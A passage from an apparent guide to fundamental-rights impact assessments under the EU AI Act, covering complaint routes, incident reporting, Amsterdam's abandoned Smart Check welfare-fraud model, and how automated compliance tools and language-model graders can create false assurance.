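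| Self-employed tenants cannot get accounts within ten days | The deadline becomes 20 days | The tenants asked for 30 and still consider 20 too short |
| A tenants' association opposes scoring claims at all | The agency will go ahead because random checks find fewer errors | The association maintains its objection |

The participants should be able to correct this record before the manager signs the FRIA. The agency can then check some disagreements against telemetry. If many self-employed tenants send their papers between day 20 and day 30, the tenants were right about the deadline.

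Publishing assessment results makes it harder to hide an objection. According to ECNL, public authorities must publish a summary of their FRIA results in an EU database, though entries on law enforcement, migration and border control will not be public. Banks and insurers do not have to publish theirs. The agency could include unresolved objections in its summary, and people outside the consultation could then add their own experience.

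### Complaints and measures when harm occurs

The agency cannot foresee every harm through consultation, so its measures under element (f) have to deal with those that occur anyway. HUDERIA ranks avoiding a harm first, then mitigating it, then restoring people to their earlier situation, and finally compensating them.

| Response | What the benefits agency might do | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
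| Avoid | Keep paying during a check | Payment records show no full stops |
| Mitigate | Let a complaints officer release withheld money the same day | The time from complaint to payment |
| Restore | Pay the arrears and ask the landlord to withdraw an eviction notice | The tenant confirms that the notice is gone |
| Compensate | Refund late fees and interest on loans | Payment records, and the household's receipts |

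Telemetry provides good evidence for the first two rows. For restoration, it can show that the money arrived but not whether the family kept its flat.

A complaint can achieve something only if someone has the authority to act on it, so the FRIA should name who may release money, who may suspend the system and who stands in when they are away. A complaints officer who can only forward the file to R17 offers little protection against R17's mistakes. The agency also needs to decide when to treat a problem as system-wide rather than as a single case, for example after three upheld complaints in a month about the same income source.

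The agency can test the complaint route before launch by entering an invented claim in the copy of the system where it plants errors. Volunteers from a tenants' group get the standard letter and try to have the payment restored, using only a phone and the instructions in the letter. The agency records how long each volunteer takes to reach someone with authority over the payment. A result such as "four of ten volunteers reached such a person within two days" is far better evidence for element (f) than a copy of the complaints procedure.

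The letter should also explain other ways to appeal or complain. A claimant may be able to appeal under national benefits law. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. That authority supervises AI systems and will not normally decide whether one household gets its rent money, so a letter that gives only its address offers the claimant little remedy.

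### Serious incidents

Some harms also trigger a legal duty to report. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

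The type of serious incident a benefits score is most likely to cause is a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, which counts even if nobody is physically hurt. If the agency identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authority too. Under the Act's 2024 text, the deadline is generally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must then inform the national bodies that protect those rights. ENNHRI counts at least 15 national human rights institutions that already have this role.

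It is hard to know when this duty starts, because whether someone has breached a fundamental-rights obligation is a legal question. Flag rates of 19 percent for group B and 9 percent for everyone else don't settle that question, but a judgment could take years, and in DUO's case it took more than a decade. The agency should therefore have a lawyer promptly examine every large disparity and every complaint that alleges discrimination, and record the reasons whenever it decides not to report. The complaint log can later show when the agency first had the relevant facts.

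The definition is also unclear about a system that discriminates while working as designed, because this is not a malfunction and the Act does not define "incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's vague terms. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft that clarifies definitions and gives examples, and invited comments until 7 November 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated in summer 2026, reported that the final version, originally due in August 2025, had still not appeared. An agency preparing for March 2028 should check for a final text before it writes its procedure.

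It is also not entirely clear when these duties start. The 2026 amendment postponed only part of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 73 on incidents and Article 86 on explanations were not postponed and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes a benefits score high-risk was postponed, so the two articles may have little effect on such scores before December 2027. All of these rules will apply by the time the agency launches.

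### Why few complaints do not mean little harm

Complaint numbers depend partly on how easy it is to complain, so a low number, which agencies often cite as a sign that a system works well, may only mean that complaining is hard. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 2,000 people in a year and 1 percent of them complain. The log contains 20 cases. If the agency then prints a phone number on every letter and accepts voice messages, and 10 percent complain, the log contains 200 cases, although the harm has not changed.

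| | People wrongly refused | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old route | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Easier route | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Easier route and half as many mistakes | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the agency has halved the harm but receives five times as many complaints as at the start. A manager with a target to reduce complaints could meet it most effectively by removing the phone number people use to complain.

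HMRC used data matching to suspend Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. Of these, 59 percent turned out to be eligible or passed the employment check, yet complaints about the benefit as a whole did not rise. A complaints dashboard would therefore have missed that most of the suspensions were wrong.

People may not complain about a system because they don't know it exists. Russo Botero and Scott describe RisCanvi, a tool that the Catalan prison system has used since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Its results inform decisions on parole and temporary release. After its introduction, prisoners received no information about the assessment or its consequences. A prisoner could hardly contest a score they didn't know existed, so a lack of complaints would not have shown that the score was fair. From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers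 of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that a system is being used on them.

Complaints also come disproportionately from people who find it easy to complain. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 fluent speakers of the local language and 1,000 people who speak it poorly. If 1.8 percent of the fluent speakers and 0.2 percent of the others complain, the log will contain 18 complaints from the first group and 2 from the second. An analyst who measured harm by counting complaints would conclude that fluent speakers suffer nine times as much.

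The share of complaints that succeed is just as hard to interpret, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 refusals are wrong, and it receives 25 complaints. Twenty come from people it wrongly refused, and these succeed, while the other five fail. The reversal rate is 80 percent, although only 20 percent of all refusals were wrong. A high reversal rate therefore proves that serious mistakes occur but doesn't show how common they are.

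A low reversal rate can also be falsely reassuring. DUO lost only about one in four court cases over alleged misuse of student grants, but the minister later reversed its fines and repayment demands because of indirect discrimination. The discrimination was a pattern across thousands of students, so no single student's file could have revealed it.

To estimate how many wrongly refused people never complained, the agency can re-examine a random sample of refusals. If 80 of 400 were wrong, then about 2,000 of all 10,000 refusals were wrong, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,400. The 20 justified complaints on file would then represent only about 1 percent of the people wrongly refused. The agency should ask some of the others why they did not complain. They may not have understood the letter, may have feared another check, or may have already borrowed the money.

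### From a complaint to the trace

A complaint becomes much more useful when the agency can connect it to the events behind it. For the holder of claim 48213, the complaints system might write this entry:

```
2028-04-03T10:12:08Z  complaint_opened  complaint=C771  claim=48213  trace=7f3a  issue=payment_withheld
```

The claimant should not have to know the trace code. The agency can print a reference number on every letter and let the complaints system find the trace. It then suspends deletion of the linked records and puts all the entries in order of time:

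| Date | Source | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March, 09:26 | Scoring log | Version 2.3.1 gave the claim 0.81 and flagged it |
| 14 March, 09:26 | Register query | The register returned last year's income |
| 14 March, 14:02 | Review log | R17 upheld the flag after 39 seconds |
| 14 March, 15:10 | Payment system | The agency held back €200 |
| 20 March | Claimant | She says that she uploaded a payslip; the log has no entry |
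| 3 April | Claimant | She has borrowed money to pay the rent |

The trace ends with the €200, while the claimant also reports a missing document and a debt. Either account could be wrong about the payslip, so the agency has to check whether the upload page was working that day. It should also ask R17 what happened during the 39 seconds.

Connected records can also help people who never complained. Suppose 14 of the 20 complaints in a year involve last year's income. The agency can search its traces for all other claims in which the register returned an outdated figure. It might find another 300, which it can then correct without waiting for more complaints. The search will find only problems that leave a pattern in the log, so it would not help someone whose letter used a humiliating phrase.

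The complaints system should keep the claimant's own words, in a restricted store if they are sensitive. A drop-down menu that offers "late payment", "wrong amount" and "other" will record the complaint from the woman in the refuge only as "other".

### What a claimant can demand under Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a deployer's decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides this right, and EU or national law may make exceptions.

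The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part, so R17's involvement does not end the benefits agency's duty to explain. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and the agency could argue that R17 made the decision. A flag that leads only to a request for a payslip may not be significant enough for Article 86 to apply, but withholding part of the rent money very probably is.

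"An automated tool assisted our officer" would not tell the claimant much. With the reconstructed trace, the agency could write: "Our software compared your claim with earlier claims and sent it to an officer to check. It used an income figure from last year. The officer agreed with the software, and we held back €200 because your income appeared higher than you had stated." She would then know to send this year's payslip and could argue that the officer relied on the wrong year's income.

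This explanation shows that the software used the outdated figure, but not that the figure caused the flag. To find out, the agency would have to rerun version 2.3.1 with the correct income and check whether the score falls below 0.75. That requires the original inputs and access to the old version, which the provider may have withdrawn when it released 2.4.0. The agency should therefore ask the provider to keep old versions available for as long as people can appeal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in an application for public benefits.

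Article 86 does not expressly entitle the claimant to the log itself. She may have other ways to get it, such as a request for her personal data or an appeal court's disclosure rules. ENNHRI argues more broadly from Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy. It argues that under European case law, people need meaningful access to the information they need to challenge a decision. For claim 48213, that information probably includes the 39 seconds, which are the claimant's best evidence that nobody read her file. An agency could describe the system's role correctly without disclosing them.

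## A complete case: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested a real system much like the benefits agency's. Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) was a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city gave its code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published its findings in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The reporters had to take these totals partly on trust. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the newsroom's published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found no sign of altered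 numbers.

### The aim

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review).

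Smart Check was meant to take over from caseworkers the job of choosing whom to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its staff showed. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since those who receive too much have to pay it back. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

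Most of these forecasts were useful because a pilot could prove them wrong. The deployer had to judge whether such gains would justify scoring every applicant.

### The model and its training data

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see which ones raised a score. The final version used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic background. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

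The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. City employees had assigned the label it was trained to predict, "investigation-worthy", and the city acknowledged that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If employees had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn the same bias. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas the old process flagged about 7 percent of people. The records were therefore weak evidence about ordinary applicants, although they were good evidence of what investigators had thought about the people they investigated.

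### The bias test on recent applications

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model's output showed only whom it had flagged, so the city needed the experts to find out which flags were wrong and needed personal data to compare groups.

It also had to decide what counted as equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model:

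| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth. The city chose the second measure, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

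This choice made the disparity look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants did 29 percent worse than Dutch ones on the city's measure, but 70 percent worse on the third measure, the false positive rate. The city's measure divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including people who needed investigating and so could not be wrongly flagged. The published rates imply that these people made up about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 percent of the Dutch ones. Both figures are far above 7 percent, so none of the rates in the table show how likely an ordinary applicant is to be wrongly flagged.

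The model failed even on the city's own measure. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias to the model's, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, nobody could have known whether the model was an improvement.

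### The correction by reweighting

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". A simple method gives each labelled Western case a weight of 1.25 and each labelled non-Western case a weight of 0.83, so that both groups count as having 50 labelled cases (40 × 1.25 and 60 × 0.83). For cases without the label, the weights are swapped, with 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. The model can then no longer learn from these data that one group is more suspect.

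Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction. After the city applied them, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

The city had tried to correct only the disparities by nationality. Lighthouse Reports later found that the original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city's own analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

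### Outside reviews and the Participation Council

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Their approval was an expert judgement of the plan and its test results, because the model had not yet selected any live applications.

The Participation Council did not approve. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. The city first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. openresearch.amsterdam, a site that gives the city's account, lists three objections:

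- Treating age, among other variables, as a sign of risk was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate. The council put fraud at about 3 percent of applications.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and continued the project. They had described an earlier bias analysis to the council at the end of 2021. But the council wrote its letter objecting to the use of age two months before the May 2022 results, so its objection did not depend on them.

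Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, objected to the reweighting. He wrote that it might help migrants as a whole while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### What a summary of passed checks would have shown

At every stage before the pilot, the city could have written a truthful and reassuring summary:

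| Stage | Summary | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Explainable model without gender or nationality | The labels came from employees' judgements |
| Participation Council | Affected people consulted, variables removed | The council had asked the city to stop |
| Test on recent applications | Bias measured and compared with caseworkers | The model had failed on nationality |
| Reweighting | Gap by nationality nearly closed, accuracy up 20 percent | The gap for parents had grown |
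| Outside reviews | Data protection officer, Commission and Deloitte approve | Nobody knew how the model would treat live applications |

The Dutch government's public list of algorithms contains a real summary. The city's entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and other risk analyses. It describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, better than staff at choosing cases, and more proportionate. It does not mention the Participation Council. The entry, last changed in September 2025, now gives the model's status as "out of use" but still lists the three advantages.

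### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on whether it began in April or June. A flag could now lead to an investigation. One enforcement employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated the application if it was, and an employee of another department made the final decision. According to the city's final evaluation, the model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, or 26 percent.

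Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The likely cause was a threshold set too low for ordinary applicants, because the model had been trained on data full of suspicious cases. The city could have seen this problem from the log alone by counting flags each week, and fixed it by raising the threshold.

The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern. Detecting the reversal required the staff's conclusions and data on each group as well as the model's flags. The cause remains unclear. Reweighting had balanced the old cases but could not ensure that new applicants would resemble them.

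The city's account of the results is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of the conflict may come from confusing numbers with proportions. For example, if investigations rise from 100 to 150 and the share that find nothing falls from 50 to 48 percent, the number that find nothing still rises from 50 to 72.

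### What the pilot left open

"Inconclusive" and "22 percent more likely" can both be fair descriptions of the same data. Suppose half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A gap of 22 percent would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated women and men alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13 percent of the time. The data would be consistent with anything from men being slightly more likely to be wrongly flagged to women being over 50 percent more likely. The uncertainty would be far greater for the small subgroups that worried de Zwart.

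The recorded outcomes were also incomplete. Staff could refer an application that the model had not flagged, which revealed some of its misses, but an irregular application that nobody questioned counted as correct. A "correct" flag meant only that an employee agreed the case needed investigating.

It is also unclear what the city could compare the model with, because two accounts differ. In the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process, so the city had no current figures for its caseworkers.

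### Objections that no result could answer

The pilot could test whether the model was more accurate than staff, but it could not settle the Participation Council's objection about proportionality. If 3 percent of the pilot's applications were fraudulent, that was about 47 applications. Even if the model had flagged all of them, about 360 of its 408 flags would have been for people who had committed no fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt. Better measurements would make both sides' numbers more precise, but someone would still have to weigh the prevented debts against the intrusion.

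De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which even perfect accuracy would not settle. The complaint about democratic control concerned events before the pilot. City council members learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

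### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. In his view, it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

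Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications, probably enough to tell whether a 22 percent gap between women and men was real. Under the same assumptions as before, the model would also have wrongly flagged another 500 to 800 people, unless the city raised the threshold. No amount of testing could have shown that the model or the caseworkers met the alderman's standard, because no sample can rule out every disparity.

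The officials still saw value in the exercise. De Koning praised the scientific approach of testing whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must. In its account, the city credits the Participation Council with improving the model and identifying the concerns that later ended the project. Bodaar concluded that it may be too early to use AI for this purpose, and said the city would not try it again on welfare applicants.

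Critics saw the result as confirmation that the city should have listened to them earlier. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said possible discrimination was one reason the council had opposed the pilot. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with rising living costs, constant demands for documents and its distrust of claimants. IJmker worried that the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

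The pilot did what an assessment should do, since its results could count against the project and the city acted on them. The Participation Council had reached the same conclusion 20 months earlier, before the model had wrongly flagged any live applicant. But stopping returned selection to the caseworkers, whose errors in the city's own test had fallen more often on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

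## How automated compliance tools can give false assurance

Compliance automation is software that collects evidence, maps it to legal duties, and fills in or scores compliance documents. Amsterdam's officials wrote their own entry on Smart Check for the government's list of algorithms, but software can now produce that kind of summary every night. This can save a deployer a lot of work, but it can also create false assurance, which is confidence that somebody has met a duty or controlled a risk when the evidence offered does not support it.

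### From an event to a status

Suppose the benefits agency connects such a tool to its scoring system. In five steps, the tool turns officer R17's review of claim 48213 into evidence:

```
1 capture   review_closed  claim=48213  officer=R17  duration=39s
2 label     AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight)
3 rule      every flag must have a review_closed entry
4 status    Human oversight: compliant (600 of 600 flags)
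5 export    evidence_2028-03.json, with a hash of the whole file
```

In the first step, the software copies the log. The second step depends on someone at the vendor having decided that entries with this name belong to Article 14. The third step leaves out the 39 seconds, because the rule checks only that an entry exists. A manager who opens the dashboard sees 600 of 600, and the hash then protects that status against later changes, just as it protects the log.

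Some tools give a number instead of a pass or fail. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe an engine by the company Kyvvu, where two of them work. Before an AI agent takes a step, the engine checks the step against a set of policies. Each policy returns a value between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of a violation, and the engine combines them:

```
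combined score = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)
```

Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. This would be the share of such steps that break at least one rule if the values were true probabilities and the policies were independent. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine's current values only express how serious a concern is, and that nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. A score of 0.40 may help staff decide what to look at first, but it can't support a statement in a FRIA about how often violations occur.

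### What the tools do well

Automation is most useful for work that people do slowly and inconsistently. Suppose the market surveillance authority asks for the records of 200 stopped payments. If a clerk needs ten minutes to find the score, the review and the payment entry for each, the work takes more than 33 hours. A tool that has already linked the entries can return all the records in one query, with the same fields in each. This matters most to a small town with three people in its benefits office and nobody to spare for compliance.

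The tools can also warn early. In the invented example, the agency discovered at its annual review that it had stopped 720 payments before an officer looked at the cases. A rule comparing two timestamps would have flagged the first one on the day it happened. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule for a while without letting it block anything, and recording which version of the rules applied at each step. A later reviewer can then reproduce the result.

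In a blog post from the monitoring company Arize (2026), a writer giving a personal view says that most of the Article 27 assessments they have seen describe what people assume the system does, while reviewed traces and measured disparities show what it did. The writer also warns that nobody can reliably reconstruct such a history afterwards. Arize sells tools that record traces, but the warning is still right, because the agency could not now discover how long reviews took in a month when it logged nothing. The post also lists the rights assessment as something the product does not do, because somebody still has to make the judgement.

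### Traccia's loan assistant

Other vendors claim more. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that converts traces from AI applications into compliance evidence. All five authors list Algen.AI, a Bengaluru company, as their affiliation, and they write as the product's developers. They demonstrate the platform on an AI assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan, a use that requires a FRIA even from private lenders.

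Naik and colleagues argue that a deployer can meet its duties, including logging, human oversight, incident management and the rights assessment, "as a natural side effect of running the application". Their own description of the demonstration supports this for only some of the work:

| Duty | What the software records by itself | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The model, the response time, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and hashes of the input and output | Sets up the logging and declares the system high-risk |
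| Human oversight (Article 14) | Who approved or rejected a trace, once somebody has | Reads the trace and decides |
| Incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Attempts to manipulate the model; model calls that ran without a safety check | Investigates each incident and closes it |
| FRIA (Article 27) | That somebody completed it | Fills in a seven-step form covering the purpose, the people affected, the risks, the mitigation and the oversight |

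The side-effect claim is sound for most of the first row, although the developer still has to add a start-up call that declares the risk level, and the two safety checks in the demonstration are marked in the code by hand. For the FRIA, the claim fails on timing alone, because the lender must finish its assessment before first use and an application cannot produce side effects before it runs. A table in the paper nevertheless lists the FRIA among artefacts "produced at runtime".

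The automatic records also reveal little about applicants. A hash of the input and output can show that somebody later changed the recommendation on file, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan or whether she then borrowed from a worse lender. The version in the paper doesn't yet evaluate the quality of the model's answers.

Naik and colleagues criticise two competing platforms for relying on questionnaires, which document the safeguards an organisation intends to have rather than the ones that ran. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Traccia's seven-step form, since a lender can type "low risk" into that too.

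The paper also makes a reasonable and much more modest claim, that Traccia supplies the logs, checks and audit trails on which compliance processes depend but does not replace those processes. A hurried buyer may miss this because the paper's product comparison lists "Yes" for Traccia under FRIA support and "No" for seven of its eight competitors.

### Seven failures and their signs

Automated compliance tools can mislead even when every component works as designed. The table lists seven ways this happens and, for each, a sign that a reader can look for in the benefits agency's files.

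| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| A proxy stands in for the duty | The status would stay green if officers stopped reading the files |
| A reader takes an article label as proof of compliance | The tool cites an article but has no written test for when the agency has met it |
| An empty field counts as no risk | A zero or "none" has no source and no date |
| The agency reuses a provider's evidence in another setting | The evidence names a different threshold, population or version, or predates the agency's own use |
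| The tool redacts a record before hashing it | The hash matches, but nobody can produce the original text |
| Summaries outlive the raw traces | Links from the summary to the traces no longer work |
| Staff work to the indicator | Results bunch just above the target |

Arize's post pairs each obligation with "the artifact that answers it". For Article 14, that artefact is a reviewer's note with a name and a time, which is evidence only that somebody recorded a decision. Kaptein and colleagues point out that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose, since nobody can properly review that many. A lender that did this would have a note on every trace, so its Article 14 records could look complete even though the actions had not been properly reviewed.

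The design of a form can leave gaps in an assessment. Microsoft's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) Template*, which accompanies its software for governing AI agents, has headings for eight areas of rights. Under each, the assessor ticks "None", "Low", "Medium" or "High". There is no box for "not known", so an assessor without information must leave the line blank or guess. Social and housing assistance is not among the eight areas, so the benefits agency could complete every line without considering the right its system is most likely to affect.

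Microsoft also matches rights to software controls. It matches the right to an effective remedy to an approval workflow, but approval by one of the agency's own officers gives a claimant no way to challenge the decision. The template's better parts include a record of consultation with affected communities and advice to involve rights experts. An agency that used those parts would probably notice that the workflow doesn't provide a remedy.

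Automated compliance tools can give false assurance when they treat missing data as zero. If the link between the complaints system and the dashboard breaks in October, the dashboard adds up an empty list and shows zero complaints for November, just as it would if nobody had complained.

The way a compliance tool counts missing evidence can greatly change its result. Suppose an agency lists twelve possible harms. It has evidence that six are minor and one is serious, but no evidence about the other five. A tool that treats missing evidence as a sign of harmlessness will report that 11 of the 12 risks, or 92 percent, are under control, when the evidence supports that conclusion for only 6.

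Reuse can make one piece of evidence look like many. If a provider's bias test is automatically copied into the FRIAs of 40 customers, an authority will see 40 files with a completed bias section, all based on one test. Article 27 allows such reuse in similar cases, so the tool should show where the test took place and what threshold it used, and require each customer to explain why its own case is similar.

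Arize's writer argues that a deployer who masks personal data inside its own system, before sending the trace anywhere, gets both a complete record and data minimisation. That works for account numbers, which a reviewer rarely needs, but not for notes that explain a case, such as the one about the claimant in hospital. Traccia replaces details such as email addresses before the text reaches the model and before the trace leaves the system. The paper doesn't specify whether Traccia's hashes cover the original or the redacted text, so a buyer should ask.

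Traccia's retention rules can also give false assurance. It keeps governance records, such as approvals and incident reports, in a separate database, while scheduled tasks delete the raw traces after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan. A lender on a plan with short retention could still have the entry "approved by reviewer" years after losing the only record of what the reviewer approved.

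The distribution of results can reveal when officers are working to meet an indicator rather than to review cases well. Suppose the agency introduces a minimum of fifteen minutes per review, and a month later 70 percent of reviews last between fifteen and sixteen minutes. Real cases vary more than that, so officers may be stretching reviews to reach the minimum. The agency can check by repeating the test with planted errors. If reviews have become much longer but officers catch no more of the wrong flags than before, the extra time has probably not improved the reviews.

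### Language models that draft or grade assessments

Some deployers ask a language model to draft an assessment, or to judge whether one is good enough. A model asked about the harm of a stopped payment will write fluently about hardship even if nobody has spoken to a claimant. The agency can test for this by running the tool on the same file with and without the interview notes from the women's refuge. If both drafts describe the harms with the same detail and confidence, the text does not depend on those notes.

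*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests whether leading language models reach the same conclusions as legal experts about compliance with the AI Act. A language model wrote the benchmark's 120 excerpts of technical documentation, each about a fictional but plausible AI system. Legal experts then marked whether, and how, each system violated particular articles of the Act.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, a November 2026 benchmark, tests how well AI assistants answer questions about the Act. It grades each answer against a checklist written for that question, so an answer that sounds right but omits a required point loses credit. The paper also cites earlier findings that models make false legal claims and fail to correct false premises. For example, a manager might ask, "Since a human makes the final decision, which parts of the FRIA can we skip?" Having a human make the final decision does not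 remove the duty, but a model might accept the premise and list parts to skip.

Close agreement with the experts in *AIReg-Bench* would show that a model rates documents much as a lawyer would, but not that the documents are true. Both the experts and the model see only the text, not the logs behind it. If the text falsely states that an officer reviews every flag before a payment stops, both may accept the claim and give the same rating. The benchmark's excerpts also imitate what a provider writes about its product, while a deployer's FRIA depends far more on local facts, such as who lives in the household and whether the complaints line is open after work.

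An agreement rate can also look high because most documents are acceptable. Suppose experts judge 100 assessments and find 10 inadequate. Two automatic graders then judge the same 100:

| | Grader that passes everything | Grader that tries |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate assessments caught | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Adequate assessments rejected | 0 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Agreement with the experts | 90% | 90% |
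| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. The second grader and the experts each call 10 percent of assessments inadequate, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. Kappa separates the two graders, but even the better one passes half of the inadequate assessments. An agency considering a grader should ask how many inadequate assessments it catches and whether anybody has tested it on FRIAs.

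According to a post from Arize, people often use a model to score a bias criterion and show the result to a risk committee without checking whether the model agrees with human judges on the cases that matter. The post calls this worse than having no metric, because it gives the committee unfounded confidence. It recommends comparing the model with human judges on a representative set of cases, examining the disagreements, and keeping the set to repeat the test as models and cases change.

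Using the same model to draft and grade the list of affected people is also risky. If it leaves landlords off the list, it will probably miss the omission when grading.

### The accusations against Delve

A 2026 dispute involved a company whose whole business was automated compliance. The accusations concern information security certification, mainly under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, not FRIAs or the AI Act.

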